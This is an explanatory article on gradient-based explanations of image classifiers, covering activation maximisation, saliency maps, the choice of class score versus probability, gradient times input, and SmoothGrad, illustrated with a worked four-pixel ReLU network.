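# Explaining a network's response to one image with input gradients and activation maximisation

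## Input gradients and activation maximisation

The input gradient of an image classifier is the derivative of one of its outputs with respect to every pixel value of a particular image. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Some researchers display the gradient as a map of the regions to which the output is most sensitive. Others change the image slightly in the direction of the gradient, recompute the gradient for the new image, and repeat until the output is much larger than it was. This procedure is a form of activation maximisation, the search for an image that makes a chosen output as large as possible. Both methods require access to the inside of the network, but neither changes its weights.

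### Images, scores and gradients

A colour photograph enters a network as a grid of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Listed in order, they form a vector, so the photograph is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Moving the image in some direction means adding a little to some entries and subtracting a little from others.

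A classifier turns this vector into a shorter list with one number per class. Much of the work on input gradients concerns convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then keeps each positive sum and replaces each negative one with zero: relu(z) = max(z, 0). Pooling layers keep the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and fully connected layers at the end combine what remains. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with five convolutional layers, about 60 million parameters and 1,000 outputs, trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet.

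The last layer gives each class c an unbounded number S_c, the class score or logit. A final function, the softmax, turns all the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j)

A class's probability can change even when its score doesn't. Suppose there are two classes, with scores 2 and 0. The first has a probability of 0.88. If the second score falls to −3, the probability of the first class rises to 0.99.

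Training adjusts the weights using backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards through the layers to find how an error depends on each weight. Continuing the same calculation to the pixels, with the weights fixed, gives ∂S_c/∂I, the derivative of the class score with respect to the image I. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives the rule for each kind of layer. A convolutional layer convolves the incoming derivative with the flipped filter. A pooling layer sends the derivative only to the position that held the largest value. A ReLU passes the derivative on if the unit's input was positive and blocks it otherwise. The input gradient of the same score differs between photographs because they activate different units.

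One forward pass and one backward pass compute all 150,528 derivatives. Estimating them by changing each pixel value slightly, one at a time, would require a separate forward pass for each change.

### The activation-maximisation objective

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, gave activation maximisation its name. They wanted to picture what a unit deep inside a trained network responds to. For a unit in the first layer this is easy, because its activation before the nonlinearity is a weighted sum of pixels and one can display the weights as an image. Deeper units have no such set of pixel weights. It is possible to search a dataset for the images that activate a deep unit most, but somebody must then decide how many to keep, what they have in common and which part of each one matters. Erhan and colleagues searched instead among all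 inputs of a given size:

x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h(x) is the activation of the unit, ρ is a constant, and ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The constraint is necessary even in the first layer, because scaling up an input with a positive weighted sum increases that sum without limit. Under the constraint, the input that most activates a first-layer unit is proportional to the unit's weights, so the method reproduces the familiar picture of those weights as an image.

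Erhan and colleagues started from random pixels, followed the gradient of a unit's activation, and rescaled the image after each step to the average norm of the examples in the dataset. They had trained their networks on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural-image patches of 12 by 12. Most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because the activation is not guaranteed to have a single maximum. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the starts no longer led to similar patterns. They thought it might be unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a high-layer unit as images get larger, but they expected convolutional networks to do better.

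Simonyan and colleagues carried the method over to such a network four years later, with a classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Since labels had guided the training, they knew which output stood for which class and could maximise it directly. Their objective is the standard starting point:

maximise over I:  S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

The first term rewards a high score for class c. The second, ‖I‖², is the sum of the squared pixel values, and it grows as the image moves away from zero. The positive constant λ sets how heavily the second term counts against the first, so a larger λ gives a fainter image with a lower score. A penalty like this, added to steer the search away from unwanted images, is called a regulariser. It has much the same effect as the fixed length in the earlier version, because no image of the same length as the image that maximises the whole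 expression can have a higher score. In this experiment, zero meant the average training image rather than black, because the network had learned from images with that average subtracted. The penalty therefore pulled the image towards the average. Simonyan and colleagues started from the zero image and added the average back at the end.

Each step of gradient ascent, with step size η, is

I ← I + η(∂S_c/∂I − 2λI)

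The process finds a local maximum, and a different start may find another.

The objective uses the score S_c rather than the probability P_c. An image can raise P_c by lowering the scores of the other classes, as the two-class example above shows, and it may then contain little of class c. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability and found the resulting images less visually prominent. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) still uses the logit for this reason.

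The squared norm limits how large the pixel values become, but it does not depend on their arrangement. Shuffling an image's pixels turns the picture to noise but leaves ‖I‖² unchanged. This matters because, as Zhu and Cangelosi point out, the input gradient often has large components in high-frequency directions, meaning patterns that alternate rapidly between neighbouring pixels. Later versions therefore add further restraints.

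*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) finds features inside a network and uses them to edit the network's weights. To visualise a feature, it maximises that feature rather than a class score or a single hidden unit. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to re-express the first network's activations through a small number of active features. Each feature here is a weighted sum of activations, which makes it a direction in a layer. The objective keeps the squared-norm penalty and adds one on total variation, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels. The procedure also shifts, rescales and rotates the image slightly at random before every step. For a feature tied to the class "golf ball", the image changed from random noise to circular shapes, and then to objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball.

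### Why a generic visualisation does not explain a photograph

The images in these three studies began as noise or a blank, which makes them generic visualisations. Such images can suggest what raises a class score or activates a hidden unit, and they improve on a collection of photographs in one respect. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue in *Feature Visualization* that optimisation separates the things that cause a response from those that merely accompany the causes.

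Activation maximisation cannot explain why a network classified a given photograph as it did, because the photograph is not part of the objective. The network, the class, the regulariser and the starting point determine the result. If a network correctly labels a photograph of an iguana and mislabels a photograph of a branch as an iguana, the generic visualisation of "iguana" is the same for both. Simonyan and colleagues stated that their class images were not specific to any particular image.

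*Feature Accentuation* (2024) gives an example of this difficulty. A photograph of an iguana raised several class scores at once in InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. Generic visualisations provided an exemplar for each class, but the exemplars had no obvious connection to anything in the photograph. A class may have many visual signs, and the photograph may contain only one of them, or one that the optimised image lacks.

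The optimised image may also differ greatly from any photograph. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used a model that predicts brain activity from images and maximised the predicted activation of a region that responds to faces. Starting from random values, they obtained images with recognisable facial features and a predicted activation of about 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face. They describe the optimised image as a super-stimulus rather than a typical example, and part of the response to their colour version came from fine texture laid over the face. An ordinary photograph may lack the features that produce the extra activation, so the optimised image is a poor guide to the photograph's smaller response.

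### Two ways to use the gradient at a photograph

To explain a response to one image, the calculation has to involve that image. The simplest way is to evaluate the input gradient there. If I₀ is the photograph, then for small changes

S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + g · (I − I₀), where g = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Near the photograph, the network behaves approximately like a weighted sum of pixels with g as the weights.

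One use of g is to display it as a gradient map, often called a saliency map, without changing the photograph. Gradient maps are one of several attribution methods, which assign each pixel or region a number for its part in an output. A gradient map can show where the score is sensitive, but it is much less informative about what the network responds to there. For example, a bright patch over an animal's head could reflect a response to the eye, the texture of the skin or the outline.

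The other use of g is to change the photograph step by step. Starting from the photograph as the seed image, one adds a small multiple of g, computes a new gradient at the changed image, and repeats. Comparing the result with the original shows which details have grown stronger and what they have turned into. DeepDream, known for filling photographs with hallucinated patterns, works in this way. So does feature accentuation, which adds a penalty for moving too far from the seed. This penalty has to measure distance from I₀, because λ‖I‖² would pull every photograph towards the same blank image.

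Activation maximisation that starts from the photograph follows the gradient over many steps, and unlike a single input gradient, every gradient after the first is computed on an altered image. The longer the optimisation runs, the more the result depends on how the network responds to images other than the photograph, and a long enough run can end in something close to a generic visualisation.

### A four-pixel network

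A network small enough to work out by hand makes these differences concrete. It takes an image of four pixels, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), and has two ReLU units and one score:

S = 3 relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2 relu(x₃ − x₄)

The first unit switches on when the first two pixels add up to more than 1, and it raises the score. The second switches on when the third pixel is brighter than the fourth, and it lowers the score.

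Let the photograph be x = (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2). The input to the first unit is 0.9 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.5, and the input to the second is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and

S = 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9

For the gradient, work backwards. The score changes by 3 for each unit of change in the output of the first ReLU and by −2 for the second. Both ReLUs are on, so each passes its derivative through at full strength. Pixels x₁ and x₂ enter the first unit with weight 1, which gives 3 × 1 = 3 for each. Pixel x₃ enters the second unit with weight 1, which gives −2 × 1 = −2, and x₄ enters it with weight −1, which gives −2 × −1 = 2. The input gradient is therefore (3, 3, −2, 2). Raising one pixel at a time by 0.1 confirms it:

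| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Score after raising this pixel by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.9 | 3 | 1.2 |
| x₂ | 0.6 | 3 | 1.2 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | −2 | 0.7 |
| x₄ | 0.2 | 2 | 1.1 |

While both units stay on, the score is 3x₁ + 3x₂ − 2x₃ + 2x₄ − 3, so the linear approximation is exact. A step of 0.01 times the gradient moves the photograph to (0.93, 0.63, 0.48, 0.22) and raises the score from 0.9 to 1.16. If x₃ falls below x₄, the second unit switches off and the gradient becomes (3, 3, 0, 0).

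With λ = 1, the generic visualisation maximises S − (x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄²). Where the first unit is on, setting the derivative 3 − 2x₁ to zero gives x₁ = 1.5, and likewise x₂ = 1.5. The other two pixels can only reduce the objective, so both are best at zero. The maximum is (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0), with a score of 6. No photograph could have these pixel values if the range is 0 to 1.

Gradient ascent from a blank image would not find this maximum. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the first unit is off and the input to the second is exactly zero, where a ReLU has no derivative. The software libraries PyTorch and TensorFlow set the derivative to 0 at that point, as *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) notes. The whole gradient is then zero, so the image never changes. A random start with x₁ + x₂ above 1 avoids the problem.

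Activation maximisation produces the same image whichever photograph is being explained. That image's last two pixels are blank, and the second unit contributes nothing to its score. For the photograph (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2), the second unit lowers the score by 0.6. The input gradient's entries for the third and fourth pixels are −2 and 2, so darkening the third or brightening the fourth would make this reduction smaller.

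## Computing a gradient map for one image

To make a gradient map, one needs a trained network, a photograph and a target, which is the output whose sensitivity the map will show. The steps are:

1. Choose the target, such as the score of the class that the network ranks highest.
2. Resize and normalise the photograph in the same way as the training images, and switch the network to evaluation mode.
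3. Run the network forward and store the activations.
4. Backpropagate from the target to the pixels, with the weights fixed.
5. Reduce the three colour derivatives at each pixel to one number.
6. Rescale the numbers and display them as an image.

Evaluation mode matters because some networks behave randomly during training. Dropout, for example, switches off a random selection of units on every pass. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) warns that, as a result, quantities from one pass don't match those from another.

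Differentiating the loss for a class can give a different map from differentiating the class score, and this choice is easy to overlook. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter in Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, introduces the method as the gradient of the loss function for a class, but its recipe differentiates the class score.

### Deriving the map

Before Simonyan and colleagues applied gradient maps to ImageNet photographs, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) had used derivatives to explain single decisions. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, they differentiated a class probability with respect to each input feature at the example being explained.

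Baehrens and colleagues used a classifier that separated *Iris versicolor* from *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*, which counted as one class, based on four flower measurements. The classifier had no usable gradient, so they fitted a smooth approximation to its decisions and differentiated that. *Iris setosa* had a smaller petal area than *Iris versicolor*, and *Iris virginica* had a larger one. A single importance value for the whole dataset could have shown that petal size mattered, but not that it had opposite effects for the two species.

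Simonyan and colleagues began from a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of pixels:

S_c(I) = w · I + b

Raising pixel i by a small amount changes this score by w_i times that amount, so the size of w_i is a reasonable measure of the pixel's importance. The weights are the same for every image.

A deep network has no such fixed weights, but near a given photograph I₀ the input gradient g supplies approximate ones. To derive this approximation, move the photograph a distance t in some direction d and treat the score as a function of t alone, F(t) = S_c(I₀ + td). By the chain rule, the slope of F at t = 0 is the sum of each pixel's derivative times the matching entry of d, which is g · d. For small t, F(t) is therefore close to F(0) + t(g · d). Replacing td with I − I₀ and collecting the constants gives the first-order Taylor expansion in the form of a weighted sum:

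S_c(I) ≈ g · I + b, where b = S_c(I₀) − g · I₀

The score is most sensitive to small changes in pixels with large derivatives, and Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to lie on the object.

In the four-pixel network, g is (3, 3, −2, 2) and g · I₀ is 3.9, so b = 0.9 − 3.9 = −3. The approximation is exact until a ReLU switches on or off. If x₄ rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the approximation gives a score of 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.9. The actual score is 1.5, because the second unit switches off once x₄ reaches 0.5. A large network has many more ReLUs, and even a small change to a photograph may switch some of them.

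### Scores, probabilities and differences

Write g_j for the gradient of the score of class j. If the target is the class score S_c, the map shows g_c. If the target is the log-probability, start from the logarithm of the softmax:

log P_c = S_c − log Σ_j exp(S_j)

Differentiating the second term gives the average of all the score gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. The gradient is therefore

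∂ log P_c/∂I = g_c − Σ_j P_j g_j

The sum includes class c itself. Because the probabilities add up to one, the gradient of log P_c also equals Σ P_j (g_c − g_j) over all classes j other than c. It therefore compares class c with every other class, giving more weight to the more probable ones. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a classifier, is −log P_c, so its gradient is the negative of this one. The gradient of P_c is P_c times the gradient of log P_c.

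A fourth option is the difference between two scores, S_c − S_d, whose gradient is g_c − g_d. This difference equals log P_c − log P_d and does not depend on the score of any other class.

We can compare these targets by giving the four-pixel network a second class with score S₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and calling the original score S₁. For the photograph (0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.2), S₂ is 0.5 and its gradient is (1, 1, 0, 0). The last column of the table shows the effect of adding 10x₄ to both scores.

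| Target | Value | Gradient | Gradient after adding 10x₄ to both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | 0.9 | (3, 3, −2, 2) | (3, 3, −2, 12) |
| P₁ | 0.60 | (0.48, 0.48, −0.48, 0.48) | unchanged |
| log P₁ | −0.51 | (0.80, 0.80, −0.80, 0.80) | unchanged |
| S₁ − S₂ | 0.4 | (2, 2, −2, 2) | unchanged |

The first two pixels matter more than the last two when the target is the class score. All four matter equally for any of the other targets, because the first unit raises both scores and part of its effect cancels. With many classes, the probability and the log-probability still have proportional gradients at any one image, so their maps look identical after rescaling. The difference of two scores can give a different map in that case, because it does not depend on the other classes' scores.

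Class probabilities depend on the scores of rival classes, which is a drawback in activation maximisation but less of one for a gradient map. When explaining why the network chose one breed of dog over another, evidence against the second breed is relevant, and the most direct target is the difference between the two breeds' scores.

A practical disadvantage of probabilities is that their gradients are close to zero when the network is confident. If P_c is 0.9999, for example, the weights on the comparisons with other classes add up to only 0.0001. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) notes that Baehrens and colleagues already knew of this problem. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, makes an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, and suggests the log-probability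 as a third option. As the formulas above show, taking the logarithm removes the factor P_c, which makes a large difference for an unlikely class but almost none when P_c is near one.

Grad-CAM can also compare classes in a similar way. It stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer and produces a coarser map. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that when Grad-CAM explains a class's probability, its map before negative values are discarded is a weighted sum of the differences between that class's score map and those of the other classes. The subtraction can remove a region that supports another class as strongly as the chosen one.

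Experiments have not settled whether the class score or the class probability is the better target. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance of gradient-based methods varied considerably between the two, and that scores gave better localisation. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examined results favouring backpropagation from the probability. It pointed out that those results measured success by the class probability, so maps computed from that probability would be expected to have an advantage.

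### Changing the score gradient without changing the probabilities

The last column of the table is an example of a general argument made by Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. They considered adding the same function of the image, q(I), to every class score. This multiplies each exponential in the softmax by exp(q), which cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the network's probabilities for every image stay exactly the same. However, the gradient of each class score becomes g_j + ∂q/∂I, and q can be any differentiable function. With q = 10x₄, the fourth pixel appears to dominate the decision, although it has no more influence than the other pixels.

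Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, confirmed on an ImageNet classifier that adding a term to the scores can change the maps computed from them without changing the network's probabilities. They also noted that further training would not remove the added term, because the training loss depends only on the probabilities.

The argument proves that the probabilities do not determine the score gradients, but not that ordinary training adds a misleading q. Srinivas and Fleuret asked why score gradients in ordinary networks have so much recognisable structure when nothing in the loss requires it. They hypothesised that the scores also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a term that strengthened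 or weakened this implicit model. They then replaced the pixels that each map ranked as least important and measured the network's accuracy. Maps from the strengthened version identified unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's maps did, and maps from the weakened version did worse.

This supports the hypothesis but doesn't explain why ordinary training would produce such a model. It also means that a score gradient may reflect what images of a class generally look like as well as how the network tells classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret advised practitioners to avoid score gradients where possible.

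The argument does not apply to probabilities, log-probabilities or differences between two scores, because q cancels in each. It also does not apply to gradients of hidden units, because q appears only in the scores. But the probabilities do not determine hidden-unit gradients either. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights doubles the unit's gradient and leaves every score unchanged.

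Srinivas and Fleuret use a second construction to show that two networks with nearly identical probabilities can have very different gradients, whichever target one chooses. They add a sine wave of tiny amplitude ε and high frequency m to the loss. This changes the loss by at most ε but can change each pixel's derivative by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, a derivative could change by 10.

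### Hidden units and comparisons with a second image

The backward pass can also start from a hidden unit h instead of a class score. The gradient ∂h/∂I shows where changing the photograph would make that unit more active. A convolutional filter has an activation at every position, so one must either choose a position or sum the activations over all of them. The gradient for a direction in a layer is the sum of the gradients of the layer's activations, weighted by the direction's components.

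Such a map shows what affects the unit, but not whether the unit affects the classification. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, combine the two. Their method, CODEC, first measures how much each hidden channel, meaning the output of one filter across all positions, contributes to the highest class score on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. A sparse autoencoder then finds groups of channels that tend to contribute together, called modes. To show what a mode uses in one photograph, CODEC keeps only the gradient paths that run through its most heavily weighted channels:

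A_i = Σ_h (∂y/∂h)(∂h/∂x_i)

Here y is the target, x_i is a pixel value, and h runs over the selected channels at every position. The first derivative in the formula measures how the hidden activation affects the target, and the second measures how the pixel affects the hidden activation. CODEC then multiplies A_i by x_i.

In the four-pixel network, the paths through the first unit give (3, 3, 0, 0) and those through the second give (0, 0, −2, 2). These two maps add up to the full gradient. Unlike the full gradient, the separate maps show which pixels affect the score through the same unit.

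For two modes associated with violins, the CODEC maps highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands in photographs of several classes. Another test removed 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes most correlated with the class "black widow". This greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on other classes largely intact. The result is good evidence that the selected channels matter to the class, but weaker evidence for the pixel maps, because the test didn't remove the highlighted parts of photographs.

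In their main CODEC experiments, Melander and colleagues used the highest class score as the target. They also offer the sum of the several highest scores and the entropy of the output, which measures the network's uncertainty. They report similarly sparse contributions with a contrastive target.

A target can also involve a second image. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization* (NeurIPS 2024), Lappe, Bognár and colleagues studied why some neurons in the macaque brain that prefer bodies also respond strongly to certain objects. They modelled each neuron's response as a weighted sum of features from an image network. For an object that activated the neuron, they searched 475 images of a computer-generated macaque for the one with the most similar features, giving more weight to features that mattered more to the neuron.

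They then computed a gradient map for each feature of the object image, smoothed it, scaled it to length one, and added the maps with these weights:

β_i = (a_i w_i)(b_i w_i) / (‖a ⊙ w‖ ‖b ⊙ w‖)

Feature i has activations a_i and b_i in the two images and weight w_i for the neuron, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If a feature is absent from either image, its β_i is zero. For example, if three equally weighted features have activations (2, 0, 1) in the object image and (2, 3, 0) in the body image, only the first has a nonzero value, β₁ = 4/(√5 × √13) ≈ 0.50.

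The weights add up to the similarity between the two images, which is also 0.50 in this example. The length of the combined map cannot exceed this similarity, because each feature map has length one and ReLU activations are never negative. A poor match therefore gives a faint map. Lappe and colleagues do not differentiate the similarity directly. Its derivative could give weight to a feature that the object image lacks, if a small change to the pixels would introduce that feature.

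### Sensitivity and contribution

A pixel can have a large derivative without having added much to the score. The derivative measures how sensitive the score is to changes in the pixel, whereas the pixel's contribution is the part of the current score credited to it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language models, draws this distinction and uses the product of gradient and input to measure contribution.

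For the four-pixel photograph, gradient times input is (3 × 0.9, 3 × 0.6, −2 × 0.5, 2 × 0.2) = (2.7, 1.8, −1.0, 0.4). The third and fourth pixels have derivatives of equal size, but the third pixel's contribution is larger in size because the pixel is brighter. The four contributions add up to 3.9, while the score is 0.9.

The bias of the first unit supplies the missing −3. This unit computes x₁ + x₂ − 1, so its bias is −1, and the score changes by 3 for each unit of change in that bias. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove the general rule for ReLU networks:

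S = Σ_i x_i (∂S/∂x_i) + Σ_n b_n (∂S/∂b_n)

The first sum runs over the pixels and the second over the biases. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* reports a numerical check in which the two sides agreed to within rounding error. The biases include the constants that batch normalisation introduces when it standardises activations. Srinivas and Fleuret found that in practical networks these constants are often much larger than the explicit biases.

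They also prove that, in general, no map with one number per pixel can both depend only on the network's local linear function and account completely for the score. A linear function of D inputs has D + 1 parameters, so a map of D numbers leaves one out. In the example, the four derivatives cannot also convey the constant −3. Their method, FullGrad, adds maps of the bias terms to the pixel map. However, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) points out that the practical version omits the biases of the fully connected layers and resizes the maps, so it does not compute the exact sum.

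Gradient times input also depends on which image counts as zero. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the method as a comparison with an input of zeros. Suppose someone subtracts 0.5 from every pixel before the image enters the four-pixel network and changes the first unit's bias from −1 to 0 to compensate. The photograph becomes (0.4, 0.1, 0, −0.3). Every score and every derivative stays the same, but gradient times input is now (1.2, 0.3, 0, −0.6). The sum is exactly 0.9, and the fourth pixel's contribution has changed from positive to negative. Zero now means mid-grey instead of black. Both references are valid, but a map of contributions has no clear meaning unless its maker states which one was used. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that this holds for all such methods and propose a checklist for reporting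 the choices.

Multiplying by the input can also make a map look better without making it more informative. *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes the input as a model-independent filter that may reduce noise in the map. If zero means black, every black pixel has a contribution of zero regardless of its derivative, so dark areas of the photograph are also dark in the map. An outline of the object in the map may therefore come from the photograph rather than the network.

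Neither quantity handles saturation well. Where the target has become flat with respect to a feature, the gradient for that feature is zero, even if the feature was decisive. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) addresses this problem with integrated gradients.

Sarpong and Commey also caution against reading gradient-based attributions as causal effects. However, a derivative does give the effect of one kind of intervention on the network's input, a tiny change to one pixel with all the others held fixed. It doesn't give the effect of changing the animal in front of the camera, which would alter thousands of pixels together.

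### Colour, sign and scale

A colour photograph has three derivatives at each position, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest in absolute value:

M_ij = max_k |∂S_c/∂I_ijk|

Here i and j are the row and column, and k is the colour channel. A pixel with derivatives (0.4, −0.7, 0.1) and a pixel with derivatives (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) both get the value 0.7 in the map. Raising all three channels by 0.01 would lower the score by 0.002 at the first pixel and raise it by 0.021 at the second. The score depends mainly on colour at the first pixel and on brightness at the second. Adding the signed derivatives would preserve this difference, but a pixel with derivatives (0.7, −0.7, 0) would then get the value 0, even though changing its colour strongly affects the score.

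Taking absolute values also hides whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. The four-pixel gradient (3, 3, −2, 2) becomes (3, 3, 2, 2), so the third and fourth pixels look the same despite their opposite effects. One reason to accept this loss is that the sign is little help in judging whether an edge matters. At the edge of an object, the score may rise when one side becomes brighter and fall when the other does, and the signs reverse if a dark object on a light background becomes a light object on a dark one. In the backdoor benchmark, gradient-based methods consistently depended on absolute values for their performance. The sign has a clearer meaning for gradient times input, where it separates pixels credited with raising the score from pixels credited with lowering it, so it is better to keep it there, for example by using two colours.

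The last step stretches the values to fill the display range. The common min-max normalisation subtracts the smallest value and divides by the range. It turns (3, 3, 2, 2) into (1, 1, 0, 0), so two pixels with substantial derivatives become black. Dividing by the maximum gives (1, 1, 0.67, 0.67). Both methods discard the overall size of the gradient. If a second photograph had a gradient of (0.03, 0.03, −0.02, 0.02), its map would look the same as the first, although its score is a hundred times less sensitive. Using a common scale or printing the maximum value beside each map allows readers to compare photographs or targets.

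### The 2013 localisation test

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to find objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. They computed maps for ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph and averaged them. They modelled the object's colours from pixels above the 95% quantile of the averaged map and the background's colours from pixels below the 30% quantile. GraphCut, an existing segmentation algorithm, then used the two colour models to separate the object from the background. They took a box around the largest connected object region as the predicted location.

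They repeated this for the five classes that the network ranked highest. The network had been trained only on class labels, and the top-5 error was 46.4%. The winner of the challenge, which had trained on object locations, had an error of 29.9%. The result improved on the group's entry from the previous year, which had used location labels and had an error of 50.0%.

This was a striking result for such a simple method, and it showed that gradients carry information about where an object is. But the result depended on GraphCut as well as the gradient map. The map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so Simonyan and colleagues used GraphCut to extend the region to parts of similar colour. The final box could therefore be correct even if the map missed most of an animal.

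Lerma and Lucas observe that a method may locate the object well without explaining why the network produced its output. They also describe the opposite case. If the training photographs of horses all contain a watermark, a network may learn to recognise the watermark and ignore the horse. A map faithful to the network's computation would then highlight the watermark, and a localisation test would count this as an error. The same test would accept a map that outlined the horse, even though the network had ignored it.

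Localisation scores therefore measure agreement with the human label, which matches faithfulness only if the network relies on the object. Even then, there is some reason to doubt that large gradients mark the relevant features. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption on four image classification benchmarks and found that normally trained networks may grossly violate it.

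Looking at the maps does not show which one is correct, because nobody knows in advance what a correct map would look like. *Saliency Maps* gives the example of a photograph of ramen that a network correctly classified as "soup bowl". One method highlighted the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl. The network could have used either set of features. Randomisation tests, which check whether a map changes when the network's weights do, can at least rule out maps that have little to do with the network.

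## Getting a clearer map from noisy gradients

A raw gradient map usually looks speckled. Bright pixels often cluster on the object, but many others are scattered across the background, and neighbouring pixels can have very different values. Researchers have produced clearer maps by averaging many gradients, by summing the gradients along a path between two images, by changing the rules of the backward pass, and by stopping the backward pass at a hidden layer. These methods all compute something other than the input gradient at the photograph, so their maps mean something different.

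### Why raw maps look noisy

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suggested that derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that look the same. They added random noise, too faint for a person to see, to a photograph and computed gradients along the straight line between the original and the noisy copy. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed significantly relative to the largest derivative in the image.

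ReLUs make such jumps possible. When the second unit of the four-pixel network switches off, the gradient jumps from (3, 3, −2, 2) to (3, 3, 0, 0), while the score hardly changes. There is no reason to expect ordinary training to make a larger network's derivatives vary smoothly.

Pooling and striding also add fine patterns to the gradient. A max-pooling layer passes the derivative to only one position in each window, and a slight change to the image can move that derivative to a neighbouring position. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two positions at a time. If the filter is three positions wide, every second position lies under two placements of the filter and the rest under only one. If every weight and incoming derivative were 1, the derivatives along a row would be 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. In two dimensions, the values 1, 2 and 4 would form a regular grid. Trained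 weights can strengthen or weaken this pattern.

Removing the pooling layers does not solve the problem. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) replaced pooling with 3 × 3 convolutions of stride 2 without losing accuracy on several benchmarks, but these convolutions have the uneven coverage just described.

Saturation distorts the map in another way. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates it with a function of one variable:

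f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x)

The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its derivative is zero, even though lowering x to 0 would lower the output to 0. A saturated feature of a photograph is dark in the gradient map for the same reason. Rescaling the map for display brightens the remaining nonzero derivatives, including those of irrelevant pixels.

The speckle may also be accurate. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case removing the speckle would make the map less faithful.

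It helps to check how the map is displayed before changing how it is computed. A few pixels often have much larger derivatives than the rest, so dividing by the maximum can leave the map almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues found that capping the values at the 99th percentile was enough to prevent this.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph, computes the gradient, repeats this with fresh noise, and averages the results:

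ĝ(x) = (1/n) Σ_k g(x + ε_k), with ε_k drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here g(x) is the input gradient at the image x, and n is the number of noisy copies. Each ε_k adds independent noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

Smilkov and colleagues expressed σ as a percentage of the range of pixel values, so for values from 0 to 255, 10% means a σ of 25.5. On Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, they judged that 10% to 20% balanced the sharpness of the map against preserving the structure of the original image, although the best level varied between photographs. The maps changed little beyond 50 copies. This is roughly as expected, because the random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many.

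It is better to average the signed gradients before taking absolute values. If a pixel's derivative is 3 in half of the copies and −3 in the other half, the signed average is 0. Averaging the absolute values would give 3, leaving the fluctuation in the map.

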